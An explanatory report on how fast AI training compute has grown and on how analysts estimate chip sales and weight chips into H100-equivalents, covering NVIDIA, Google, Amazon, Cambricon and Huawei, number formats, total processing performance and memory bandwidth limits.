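
| Source of growth | Factor per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Share |
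|---|---|---|---|
| More chips per run | 1.7× | 0.23 | 42% |
| Longer runs | 1.5× | 0.18 | 32% |
| Faster chips | 1.4× | 0.15 | 26% |
| Product | 3.6× | 0.55 | 100% |

The product is 3.6-fold a year, below the headline fivefold. Rounding cannot explain the difference, since the highest values that would round to these factors multiply to only 3.9. Rising utilisation, which the split leaves out, could explain some of it, but a rise from 20% to 60%, the full typical range, would provide the missing factor of 1.4 a year for only slightly more than three years.

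More likely, the two figures describe different things. The split starts in 2018 and includes only models whose chips and running times are known, while the fivefold rate starts in 2020 and covers only language models. An estimate of supercomputer growth fits the lower figure. According to Heffernan, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) by Konstantin Pilz, Robi Rahman and others found that the 16-bit performance of leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year, as the number of chips and the speed of each both rose about 1.6-fold. Multiplying that by the 1.5-fold annual growth in running time gives about 3.8-fold a year.

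Splitting the fivefold yearly growth into its components requires figures for the same period. Epoch AI estimates that running time has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, which leaves a factor of 3.6 for the number of chips, their speed and their utilisation together. This is close to the 3.3-fold yearly growth in the capacity of the largest data centre. If faster chips still contribute 1.4-fold and utilisation is steady, the number of chips per run has grown about 2.6-fold a year.

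### Why runs cannot keep getting longer

Epoch AI could estimate the running time of 38 language models that were released after 2020 and were among the five largest at release. The researchers fitted a line to the logarithm of running time and found that running times grew 1.4-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 1.5.

This part of the growth has a limit, because a developer that starts a run commits to the chips and training methods of that day. Suppose a company wants to release a model on a fixed date. Starting earlier gives it more time to compute, but with older chips and less efficient methods. If *d* is the length of the run in years and *g* is the rate at which chips and methods together improve, the value of the run is proportional to

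d × e^(−g × d)

This is largest when d = 1 ÷ g. Up to that point, an extra month of computing adds more than a month of progress would, and beyond it the company would do better to start later.

Epoch AI assumes that each year, better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third, and a dollar buys 1.35 times as much hardware performance as the year before. Together these make a 4.05-fold improvement a year, so *g* is the natural logarithm of 4.05, or 1.40, and the longest worthwhile run is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. This limit depends heavily on how fast methods improve, which is the least certain input. It is about twelve months if they improve twofold a year and under six if they improve sixfold. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the limit is 6.1 to 14.2 months.

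If the trend since 2020 continues, the longest runs will reach the limit around May 2027 (interval August 2025 to September 2029). Runs would then stop getting longer. If everything else grew as before, total compute would grow 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, doubling every 6.5 months instead of every 5.2. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster or by spreading a run over several data centres.

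If a company could use only the chips it had on the first day of a training run, growing budgets would make the limit even shorter. With budgets that triple each year, the same formula gives a limit of less than five months. Epoch AI leaves this effect out of its main estimate because engineers can add newly bought chips during a run.

A similar objection applies to methods. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling on the forum LessWrong, suggests in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic probably continue pre-training existing models between releases. If so, they can adopt some improvements along the way, and the nine-month limit is less strict. The length of a run is also harder to determine when one release is a further-trained version of the last.

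### Secret runs and estimates that were too high

A regression includes only models with a compute figure, and many have none. Epoch AI's 2025 study had figures for 44 of the 70 notable base models released in 2023. Epoch's database also misses models that no developer has announced, and it dates the others by their release, which can be months after training. In August 2026 Anthropic already had an internal model that predicted text almost as well as Claude Fable 5.2, which it released later. The pre-training loss was 0.238 for the internal model and 0.237 for Fable 5.2, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A constant delay between training and release doesn't change the estimated growth rate, but a lengthening delay makes growth look slower than it is.

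When developers don't publish their training compute, the figures are outsiders' estimates. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including models that advanced the frontier of capability, used less than 10^26 operations, many of them considerably less. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, wrote that people often overestimate the compute needed to train its models, as 机器之心 reports. He also clarified that the 10^26 figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training.

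Anthropic had earlier corrected Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, after it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. It told him that Sonnet was not a 10^26-FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, according to 24 Канал's *Anthropic створила ШІ, який "вміє думати" у рази дешевше за конкурентів*.

Nesov's comment shows how a careful estimate can go wrong. Nesov had guessed, partly from Anthropic's prices, that the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 series took 3 × 10^26 operations in an 8-bit format, on the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s. After Kaplan's disclosure, Nesov revised this to 25,000 H100s and a 16-bit format. With half as many chips, each running at half the speed, the estimate fell to a quarter of the original, or 7.5 × 10^25 operations. Anthropic has not confirmed either guess, and its disclosure does not specify which models were below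 10^26. Nesov thinks the larger Mythos and Fable models may well have exceeded that level.

The effect on a growth rate depends on when the errors arose. A constant overestimate would leave the slope unchanged. Suppose instead that estimates were accurate in 2020, when OpenAI published GPT-3's compute, and that the error then grew steadily until 2026:

| Overestimate by 2026 | True growth, if the measured rate is 5× a year |
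|---|---|
| 2-fold | 4.5× |
| 3-fold | 4.2× |
| 3.8-fold | 4.0× |
| 10-fold | 3.4× |

A threefold error therefore leaves the true rate inside Epoch AI's interval of four to six, though close to its lower end. If the problem is limited to Anthropic, these are worst cases, because accurate figures for other companies would reduce the error in the fitted rate. Nobody has published a comparable check for those companies. A bootstrap would not reveal a bias shared by the estimates, because it resamples those same estimates.

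Correcting one model's compute estimate can change the growth rate fitted to a short list, either by moving the model on the chart or by changing which models belong in the sample. The seven models above that ranked first or second at release give a rate of 4.2-fold a year. Adding a Claude model from May 2026 lowers the rate to 3.9-fold if the model used 3 × 10^26 FLOP, Nesov's old guess for Opus 4, and to 3.4-fold if it used 10^26, the most that Kaplan's figure allows for most models. If it used less than Llama 3.1 405B's 3.8 × 10^25, it would not rank in the top two, and the rate would stay at 4.2-fold.

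Errors in compute estimates affect counts of models above a legal threshold more than they affect fitted growth rates. Epoch AI's 2025 study projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high scenario. If an estimate of 3 × 10^26 FLOP is three times too high, the model's true compute is exactly at the threshold, so a tally based on outside estimates could have included many Claude models that belong below it.

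机器之心 reports that Kaplan also expects a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26, because training methods are improving so fast. The developer would still use large amounts of compute for experiments and synthetic data. In that case, the five largest models by compute would no longer be the five most capable, and a trend fitted to them would describe the developers that use the most compute on single runs.

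### What Grok 4 can anchor

Grok 4 is the largest training run Epoch AI knows of. Even if Epoch's estimate of its compute is double the true figure, it supports the claim that at least one developer had passed 10^26 FLOP by July 2025. The estimate is compatible with Kaplan's figures, which concern a different company. Together, they imply that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than a fifth as much training compute as Grok 4.

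However, a single training run cannot determine a growth rate. Compute grew 4.2-fold a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4, but the rate would be 3.6-fold if Grok 4 used half the estimated compute and 4.8-fold if it used double. Secret runs may also have used more compute than the largest known run.

The fitted growth rate can be used to check whether the trend has continued. Fivefold growth a year from Grok 4 would put the record at 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by July 2026 and about 5 × 10^27 by December. No known run comes near either figure. Anthropic has postponed pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks for safety work, and Nesov guesses that model will use 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, a quarter of his earlier estimate. Some developer may have trained a larger model in secret, but the public evidence for fivefold annual growth since mid-2025 is weak.

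## Counting chips

Chip sales show how much compute is available even when developers keep their training runs secret. Chip designers rarely publish how many accelerators they sell, but most are listed companies that must report their revenue. Analysts divide that revenue by an estimated price per chip to estimate how many were sold.

### From NVIDIA's revenue to units

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-sales database starts from the compute revenue that NVIDIA reports each quarter. This revenue excludes networking equipment, such as the cables and switches between chips, but includes servers, software and cloud services. It came to $102.3 billion in the financial year ending in January 2025 and $111.0 billion in the next nine months.

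Epoch AI first subtracts between 1% and 5% of NVIDIA's data-centre revenue for software and cloud services. Revenue from server parts is harder to remove. NVIDIA sells some accelerators inside complete servers, which by one estimate cost 38% more than the eight chips they contain. Most buyers get their servers from other companies, such as Dell, so these parts probably make up less than a tenth of the revenue. Epoch AI uses wider ranges for chip prices instead of subtracting them.

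The researchers next divide the revenue among chip models, based mostly on what NVIDIA tells investors. In the quarter to January 2025, for example, the company had about $11 billion in Blackwell revenue. They then estimate an average price for each model from press reports, analysts' estimates and remarks by NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Their range for the B200 is $33,000 to $42,000, so $11 billion would have bought between 262,000 and 333,000 chips.

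To account for uncertainty in the inputs, the full model draws a random value for each one from its range, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times. For the first quarter of 2025, Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA sold 521,000 B200s, with a 90% interval of 444,000 to 609,000.

### Checking the estimate against NVIDIA's figures

In late 2025 Huang disclosed how many chips of each generation NVIDIA had sold through October, excluding China.

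| Generation | Epoch AI's estimate | NVIDIA's figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | 4.3 million | 4 million | +8% |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |
| Both | 6.84 million | 7 million | −2% |

The two errors nearly cancel in the total number of chips but not in computing power, because a Blackwell chip has about 2.5 times the peak speed of an H100. The estimated mix has 7% less computing power than NVIDIA's figures imply. Overcounting old chips and undercounting new ones also makes growth look slower than it was.

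The researchers may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper or assumed Blackwell prices that were too high. Rounding is an unlikely explanation, since a chief executive is more likely to round sales down than up. Huang gave Hopper's revenue as $100 billion, or $25,000 per chip. Epoch AI's split gives Hopper about $126 billion, which fits 4.2 million chips only if the average price was about $30,000.

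The Hopper comparison is not a fully independent test. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the researchers fixed an error in January 2026 that had made the model use higher prices than intended. The corrected model estimated more Hopper chips than NVIDIA had disclosed, so they raised their price assumptions, and the total hardly changed. The Blackwell estimate, which was off by 15%, is therefore better evidence of the method's accuracy.

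### Estimates for other chip designers

Google has used most of its TPUs itself, so analysts start from what it pays Broadcom, which supplies the chips. Broadcom's revenue from AI chips was $12.2 billion in its 2024 financial year, and its executives put custom accelerators at 65–70% of that, or $8–8.5 billion. Meta, the other main customer, disclosed spending $987 million with Broadcom because Broadcom's chief executive sits on Meta's board. Subtracting that leaves $7–7.5 billion for Google.

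Neither company publishes a price per TPU, so Epoch AI builds one from the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and other parts. For TPU v7 (Ironwood) these come to about $5,000. If 60% of the price is Broadcom's gross margin, then

price = cost ÷ (1 − margin) = $5,000 ÷ 0.4 = $12,500

A 50% margin would make the price $10,000, and a 65% margin would make it $14,300. The mix of TPU types matters more. Google spent about $12 billion on TPUs in 2025, enough for one million v7s or 2.9 million of the cheaper v6e. When Epoch AI revised its assumptions about the mix and Broadcom's margins in January 2026, its estimate of total TPU computing power rose by 36%, but its estimate of the number of chips rose by only 5%.

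Google's share of Broadcom's revenue is also becoming harder to isolate. Broadcom has begun shipping a chip for OpenAI, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*.

The best evidence for Amazon is its statement to investors in February 2026 that more than 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips had "landed", which could mean either delivered or running. Epoch AI had previously estimated 2.5 million, 1.8 times as many. That estimate relied heavily on two data centres that Amazon built for Anthropic. Satellite images and company statements suggested that the two held about a million chips, but Epoch had to guess what share of Amazon's total this was. In its January table, Epoch wrote that it was "relatively confident" of more than 2 million.

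Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says most of its intervals run from about two thirds to one and a half times the central estimate. An interval of that width around 2.5 million would not have included Amazon's figure.

The Chinese designer Cambricon publishes a total number of units, but this includes cheap chips for small devices as well as accelerators. Epoch AI separates them as follows:

1. Growth rates in Cambricon's 2025 report imply that it sold 38,943 chips in 2024 and produced 25,042. The researchers treat the 25,042 as accelerators, which fits outside estimates of 25,000 to 26,000.
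2. The other 13,901 chips brought in 6.54 million yuan, or about 471 yuan each.
3. In 2025 the small chips brought in 3.39 million yuan. At the same price, that is about 7,200 chips.
4. Cambricon sold 117,436 chips in total in 2025, so about 110,200 were accelerators.

The correction has a large effect on growth. Cambricon's total unit sales tripled between 2024 and 2025, while its accelerator sales grew 4.4-fold.

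For Huawei, the researchers rely on other analysts' figures for 2025, which range from the US Commerce Department's 200,000 chips to about 800,000 from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The lower figure may cover only chips made entirely within China.

### What counts as one chip

A Blackwell accelerator contains two pieces of silicon, called dies, in a single package. Huang's slide counted each die as a GPU, so it showed 6 million Blackwells where most analysts would count 3 million. Hopper has one die per package. Adding the slide's Blackwell figure to the 4 million Hoppers would give 10 million GPUs instead of 7 million, and part of the apparent jump in unit sales would come from the new definition. NVIDIA's NVL72 rack can likewise be counted as 36 "superchips", 72 packages or 144 dies.

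Google's TPU 8i Max now raises the same problem because it puts two chips in one package, as The Indian Express' *Google unveils new AI chip variants as cloud demand surges* reports. A series can count either packages or dies, but it has to use the same unit for every generation.

Chips with similar names can also differ greatly in computing speed. NVIDIA made the H20, a cut-down Hopper chip, to comply with US limits on exports to China. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA sold 362,000 H20s in the first quarter of 2025, more than the 329,000 H100s and H200s it sold elsewhere. An H20 has only 15% of an H100's peak 8-bit speed. H20s made up 30% of the accelerators NVIDIA sold that quarter but provided 3% of the combined peak 8-bit speed.

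Small in-house chips have a similar effect. Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed hundreds of thousands of its MTIA chips, most of them probably early versions with a small fraction of an H100's speed. Estimates of how many pre-Trainium2 chips Amazon added in 2024 range from 200,000 to a million. With 1.4 million Trainium2s, the total is between 1.6 and 2.4 million chips, a difference of 50%. The older chips are only about 30% as powerful as Trainium2s, so total computing power differs by about 16%.

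According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million chips by late 2025. The computing power sold by then was also about 20 million H100-equivalents, because weaker chips, such as the H20 and Google's early TPUs, happened to offset the stronger Blackwells. NVIDIA had sold about half of the chips and more than 66% of the computing power.

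### Made, sold, installed and retired

The number of chips also depends on when the analyst counts them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components assumes that a factory finishes a chip's silicon about ten weeks before the designer sells the finished product. Designers may hold stock for longer. Reuters reported that NVIDIA had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, probably for Chinese customers who were waiting for export approval. A count of production rather than sales would include these chips, which equal a sixth of all the Hopper chips in the estimate above.

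Epoch AI aims to count chips that have been delivered and are ready to install. Buyers still need servers, a building and electricity to use these chips. When power is short, new chips can sit in warehouses, so sales may rise well before usable compute does.

The database does not subtract chips that owners have retired, although chips probably last only three to six years. So far this makes little difference. NVIDIA sold about a million A100s and A800s (a Chinese version of the A100) in 2022 and 2023. If owners had scrapped all of them by the end of 2025, the world's stock would have lost about 5% of its chips and less than 2% of its computing power. Retirement will matter more if sales growth slows, because old chips will then be a larger share of the total.

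Epoch AI found that a median of 3.9 years passed between the release of a leading chip and the last frontier model trained on it. The chip is not necessarily retired then, because owners can still use it for smaller models or for serving users.

### Unit growth when the chips change

NVIDIA's sales show why a chip count is a poor measure of compute across generations. The table compares Epoch AI's estimates for the same quarter of two different years.

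| NVIDIA chip | Sold in Q3 2024 | Sold in Q3 2025 | Peak 8-bit speed (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, H200 | 791,000 | 127,000 | 1 |
| H20 | 274,000 | 17,000 | 0.15 |
| B200 | 0 | 347,000 | 2.5 |
| B300 | 0 | 541,000 | 2.5 |
| **All chips** | **1,066,000** | **1,032,000** | |
| **Combined speed, in H100s** | **832,000** | **2,373,000** | |

The number of chips fell by 3%, well within the margin of error, while their combined speed grew 2.9-fold. The number didn't grow partly because the US government blocked H20 exports in April 2025. Excluding the H20, unit sales grew by 28% and combined speed tripled. Either way, measuring compute by unit sales would miss most of the growth.

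Google's TPUs in 2026 are a milder case. Broadcom's third-quarter shipments rose 65% to 800,000 chips, while their total computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, by Epoch AI's estimate. The average TPU's peak speed therefore rose from about 2.1 to 2.5 times an H100's. On a logarithmic scale, 72% of the growth in computing power came from more chips and 28% from faster ones.

The new average is slightly above Ironwood's 2.3, which suggests that Broadcom was already shipping some of Google's next generation of chips. This fits CRN's report that production shipments of the TPU 8i began in Broadcom's third financial quarter. However, both shipment figures are rounded, so the difference is weak evidence on its own.

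### Where a chip count is useful

A count by model is the right starting point for questions about manufacturing, because each chip needs a known amount of silicon, memory and packaging regardless of its speed. The 541,000 B300s in the table carry 288 GB of memory each, or 156 million GB in total. Epoch AI assumes that memory goes into a package about eight weeks before the chip is sold, so it assigns two thirds of this memory demand to the previous quarter.

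Nearly all leading AI chips go through advanced packaging at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Analysts expect TSMC to expand this packaging from about 70,000 wafers (discs of silicon) a month at the end of 2025 to about 100,000 a month at the end of 2026. If the number of packages per wafer stays the same, monthly chip output can rise by about 40%. Larger packages would lower that figure, even if each one did more computation.

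Counts also help to trace smuggled chips. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. H100 servers have typically cost about $35,000 per accelerator. At that price, the $3.2 billion gap would be about 90,000 chips, a number that investigators could compare with missing deliveries. Smugglers may charge more, so the true number may be lower. For all routes through the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

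Physical inspection also depends on counting. An inspector in a data centre can count accelerators and compare the number with delivery records, but needs access to the owner's logs or measuring equipment to check how much computation they have done.

### Power as a measure of volume

Large buyers increasingly describe their orders in electrical power. In MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, describes agreements for five gigawatts of TPU-based compute for Anthropic from 2027 and three gigawatts of chips for Meta through 2028. This suits multi-year contracts because the site and its power supply are easier to settle in advance than the number of chips.

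Analysts can estimate the power chips need by multiplying their number by their maximum rated power. The chips that Epoch AI had counted by January 2026 needed more than 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). A whole data centre draws roughly twice as much as its chips, because of cooling, networking and other equipment. The next table uses that factor of two to show what one gigawatt of data-centre power could run, except for Rubin, where it uses NVIDIA's own whole-site figure.

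| Chip | Site power per chip | Chips per gigawatt | Combined 16-bit peak, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 800 W | 1,250,000 | 390,000 |
| H100 | 1,400 W | 710,000 | 710,000 |
| B200 | 2,400 W | 420,000 | 1,050,000 |
| B300 | 2,800 W | 360,000 | 900,000 |
| Rubin GPU | 2,500 W | 400,000 | 1,620,000 |

Moving from A100s to Rubin chips cuts the number of chips per gigawatt by two thirds but raises their combined peak performance fourfold. Growth in power therefore understates growth in compute. Epoch AI says computation per watt improves by roughly 40% a year, but also says it doubles every 2.7 years, which is only 29% a year. NVIDIA's ratings for the A100 and B200 fit the lower figure, at 28% a year. The higher figure fits the largest data centres, whose computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year while their power has grown 2.3-fold.

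Estimating hardware from a site's power supply has some advantages over counting chips. The estimate does not depend on whether a package counts as one GPU or two. It also excludes chips in warehouses, because the power supply limits how much hardware can run at the site at once. But a site may use less than its full supply, and the supply alone does not show which chips the site runs.

For NVIDIA's chips, power follows spending more closely than it follows compute. At Epoch AI's prices, the A100, H100, B200 and B300 are all rated at 28 to 33 watts per $1,000. Google pays much less for its TPUs, so Ironwood is rated at 82 watts per $1,000. If TPUs become a larger share of new chips, total power could grow faster than spending even if neither company changes its prices or designs.

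## Weighting chips by performance

A performance-weighted index turns a chip count into computing capacity with a simple sum:

capacity = Σ (number of chips of type *i* × weight of type *i*)

The weight is usually the chip's performance divided by that of a reference chip. Analysts have to choose a measure of performance, which can come from specification sheets, a model of a particular workload, or measured tests. The resulting weights roughly agree for some pairs of chips but differ by more than a factor of ten for others.

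### H100-equivalents

The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, or H100e. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak rate of dense 8-bit operations by the H100's rate, 1,979 trillion per second, and multiplies the result by the number of chips. It chose the H100 because that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Google's TPU7x, at 4,614 trillion operations per second, has a weight of 2.33, so a million of them count as 2.33 million H100e.

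The next table applies the formula to the chips sold in the third quarter of 2025, using the January 2026 estimates behind Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

| Designer | Chips | H100e | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 1,032,000 | 2,373,000 | 2.30 |
| Google | 781,000 | 796,000 | 1.02 |
| Amazon | 575,000 | 388,000 | 0.67 |
| Huawei | 200,000 | 132,000 | 0.66 |
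| AMD | 114,000 | 203,000 | 1.77 |
| **Total** | **2,702,000** | **3,892,000** | **1.44** |

NVIDIA sold 38% of the chips but 61% of the capacity. Amazon's share is probably too high on both measures, because these estimates predate its disclosure of how many Trainium2 chips it had.

Epoch AI uses 8-bit ratings because it understands that developers now widely run models in 8-bit formats and that the major laboratories also train in them. It adds that another format would usually give similar weights, because halving the number of bits tends to double every chip's speed.

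Epoch AI's definition allows either integer or floating-point ratings. It gives Google's TPU v6e a weight of 0.93, which matches the chip's integer speed. The v6e is half as fast with 8-bit floating-point numbers, so a developer training in that format would get 0.46 H100e from each chip. The choice matters far more for NVIDIA's B300, which has a weight of 2.53 based on floating-point speed but 0.08 based on integer speed.

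Mislabelled ratings can also distort the weights. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* gives the B200 a dense 8-bit speed of about 10,000 TFLOP/s, twice NVIDIA's rating. The 10,000 figure is the chip's dense 4-bit speed. Using it as the 8-bit rating would make each B200 count as 5.1 H100s instead of 2.5.

### Total processing performance

Total processing performance, or TPP, is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the number format. The H100 peaks at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. For a chip that supports several formats, TPP is the highest of their products. If a chip doubles its speed by halving the number of bits, its TPP doesn't change.

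The US government uses TPP to decide which AI chips need an export licence. Its October 2023 rules set a main threshold of 4,800 and a lower one of 1,600 for chips with high performance relative to their silicon area. The A100, at 4,992, is just above the main threshold. The think tank IFP puts the H100 and H200 at almost ten times the threshold, which fits the lower threshold, since their TPP is 3.3 times the main one.

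In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) estimate that proposed changes to these controls could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. Both figures are consistent with comparing the B300, at a TPP of about 56,000, first with the H20 and then with the H200. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but larger and faster memory, so a gap measured in TPP leaves out much of what makes the H200 useful for running models.

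For most chips, weights based on TPP, 8-bit speed and 16-bit speed are the same. The next table sets the H100 at 1.

| Chip | Weight at 16 bits | Weight at 8 bits (H100e) | TPP | Weight by TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 2,368 | 0.15 |
| A100 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 4,992 | 0.32 |
| H100, H200 | 1 | 1 | 15,832 | 1 |
| TPU7x | 2.3 | 2.3 | 36,912 | 2.3 |
| B200 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 40,000 | 2.5 |
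| B300 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 60,000 | 3.8 |
| Rubin GPU | 4.0 | 8.8 | 140,000 | 8.8 |

The exceptions are NVIDIA's two newest chips, which will make up a growing share of the total.

### How many H100s is a GB300 worth?

The GB200 is a B200 chip in a rack that links 72 of them, and the GB300 is the equivalent for the B300. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) lists 4-bit speeds of 720,000 TFLOP/s for a GB200 rack and 1,080,000 for a GB300 rack, or 10,000 and 15,000 per chip. Both racks read from memory at 576 terabytes per second, or 8 per chip, and NVIDIA rates both chips at 5,000 TFLOP/s for 8-bit floating-point numbers. The GB300's gain in peak speed is therefore entirely in 4-bit arithmetic.

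Each GB300 counts as 5,000 ÷ 1,979 = 2.5 H100s on 8-bit speed and 60,000 ÷ 15,832 = 3.8 on TPP. The TPP ratio depends on the version of the chip. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the B200 and B300 separately from the 72-chip racks, at 9,000 and 13,500 TFLOP/s for 4-bit numbers. The B300 is again 1.5 times as fast as the B200, but its TPP is only 3.4 times the H100's.

The choice of weight affects estimates of a large site's computing capacity. Colossus 2 contains 110,000 GB200s and 440,000 GB300s, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*. Together they are equivalent to 1.4 million H100s when weighted by 8-bit speed and 1.9 million when weighted by TPP.

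Weighting GB300s by TPP also raises the estimate of world growth. By Epoch AI's count, NVIDIA had sold 1.5 million GB300s by the end of 2025. The weighting raises the world total from 20 million H100-equivalents to 21.9 million. NVIDIA sold all of these GB300s in 2025, so growth in the world's stock that year rises from threefold to 3.3-fold.

The right weight depends on how developers use the chip. If they train at 8 or 16 bits, a GB300 has the peak speed of 2.5 H100s. If they move from 8-bit training on H100s to 4-bit training on GB300s, peak operations per second per chip rise 7.6-fold. TPP counts each 4-bit operation as half an 8-bit one, which gives a weight of 3.8. That discount is a convention and doesn't measure how much a 4-bit operation contributes to training.

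### Fixed and changing number formats

Older series mostly use 16-bit speed, partly because chips before the H100 had no 8-bit floating-point format. Del Sozzo and colleagues studied NVIDIA's data-centre chips from the mid-2000s to 2025 and found the following doubling times.

| Measure | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 1.43 years | 62% |
| 32-bit speed | 1.67 years | 51% |
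| 64-bit speed | 2.05–3.79 years | 20–40% |
| Memory size and bandwidth | 3.29–3.41 years | about 23% |

Scientific simulations often need 64-bit numbers, and NVIDIA has given them less priority as AI has become more important to its business. A laboratory that runs climate models would therefore see performance improve much more slowly than one that trains language models, even if both bought the same chips.

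Estimates vary even for the same number format. Heffernan cites an Epoch AI estimate from October 2024 that 16-bit speed grows 36% a year, compared with 62% in the table. Del Sozzo and colleagues say such gaps arise because the lower estimates cover many rarely used devices and treat Tensor Cores, NVIDIA's matrix circuits, separately from the rest of the chip. Del Sozzo's team combines them, which better reflects the speeds that AI developers gained. But the introduction of Tensor Cores in 2017 caused a one-time jump in speed, so the 62% rate is better as a description of past growth than as a forecast.

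A series grows even faster if it switches to shorter formats as chips adopt them. The next table lists one NVIDIA chip for every two years, with its performance at 16 bits and in the shortest floating-point format it supports.

| Chip | Year | 16-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | Speed in shortest format (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 312 (16-bit) |
| H100 | 2022 | 989 | 1,979 (8-bit) |
| B200 | 2024 | 2,500 | 10,000 (4-bit) |
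| Rubin GPU | 2026 | 4,000 | 35,000 (4-bit) |
| **Growth per year** | | **1.5×** | **2.2×** |

Over the six years, speed grew 13-fold at 16 bits and 112-fold in the shortest format. On a logarithmic scale, shorter formats account for 46% of the 112-fold growth. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticize "Huang's law", a popular description of NVIDIA's progress, for mixing formats in the same way, because it compares 16-bit speeds on old chips with 4-bit speeds on new ones. They calculate that this nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress. They also doubt that formats can keep getting shorter; two more halvings from 4 bits would leave one bit per number.

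The gain is still real for training if developers use the shorter format and the model learns as well as before. A training run needs the same number of operations in any format, so chips that perform them faster can complete a larger run in the same time. But the full gain on the specification sheet applies only to calculations in the new format. If these take up a share *p* of the original running time and become *s* times as fast, the whole run speeds up by

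1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

If matrix multiplication takes 80% of a training run's time, doubling its speed makes the run 1.67 times as fast, and quadrupling it makes the run 2.5 times as fast. Any loss of quality reduces the benefit further. If the model needs 5% more tokens to reach the same quality, the speedup from doubling falls from 1.67 to 1.59.

A series that switches number formats when a chip is released would count the gain before developers had it. The H100 offered 8-bit floating-point numbers two years before DeepSeek trained V3 with them. DeepSeek's chips also sustained about the same speed at 8 bits as Meta's did at 16 bits for Llama 3.1 405B. The two runs differed in model design and in the links between chips, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the format, but it shows that a higher rated speed doesn't guarantee a higher speed in practice.

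### Why memory and links limit some workloads

A B200 can perform 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second but can read only 8 trillion bytes per second from its main memory, or one byte for every 625 operations. An 8-bit weight takes up one byte, and applying it to one token takes two operations. The chip must therefore apply each weight it reads to about 310 tokens, or its arithmetic circuits will sit idle part of the time.

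Training usually meets this condition because each batch contains many thousands of tokens. The first stage of inference, prefill, usually meets it too, since the model processes a whole prompt at once. In the second stage, decoding, the model produces its answer one token at a time. Serving many users together lets them share each read of the weights, but the chip must also reread each user's separate cache of stored results from the earlier text for every new token.

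Epoch AI gives the example of Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, running on a GB200 rack. At 4 bits, the weights take up 500 gigabytes, and the rack takes 0.87 milliseconds to read them. It reads them once per token, so a 1,000-token answer takes at least 0.87 seconds, even for a single user. With prompts of 8,000 tokens, each additional user adds about 0.5 milliseconds of reading and 0.3 milliseconds of calculation to the decoding of a 1,000-token answer, so calculation never becomes the bottleneck in decoding, however many users are added. In prefill, calculation takes longer than reading at any number of users.

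These times assume peak performance. The researchers compared the model with 111 real tests and found that it fitted best if chips achieved 65% of their peak calculation speed and 30% of peak memory bandwidth. The bandwidth figure also reflects time lost to communication between chips, which the model leaves out.

When a model is too large for one chip, the chips holding its parts have to exchange results at every layer, so the speed of the links between them becomes important. According to ChinaTalk, eight linked B200s can read their own memories at a combined 64 terabytes per second but exchange data at only 14.4. H100e doesn't account for link speed, so each of DeepSeek's H800s counts as a full H100 despite its slower links.

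ChinaTalk illustrates this with a thought experiment about two countries that each have 2 million H100e. One has 1.55 million chips, many of them new and tightly linked, while the other has about 7 million, mostly old or weak. ChinaTalk argues that only the first could train frontier models. Better software could narrow the gap, but spreading a run over more than four times as many chips requires much more communication, which an H100e total doesn't measure.

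Memory bandwidth has also grown more slowly than computing speed. At the rates Del Sozzo and colleagues report, 16-bit speed grows about 127-fold in ten years, while memory bandwidth grows about eightfold. To use its full speed, a chip at the end of that period would have to do about 16 times as many operations for each byte it reads as a chip at the start.

Epoch AI nevertheless estimates that the world's total memory bandwidth is growing 4.1-fold a year, faster than its total computing speed, which is growing 3.4-fold. The two findings are compatible because one covers NVIDIA's designs over two decades and the other covers recent sales of all chips. Some recent chips, such as the H200, improved only the memory. The H200 reads at 4.8 terabytes per second, compared with about 3.35 for the H100.

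### The Inference Performance Index

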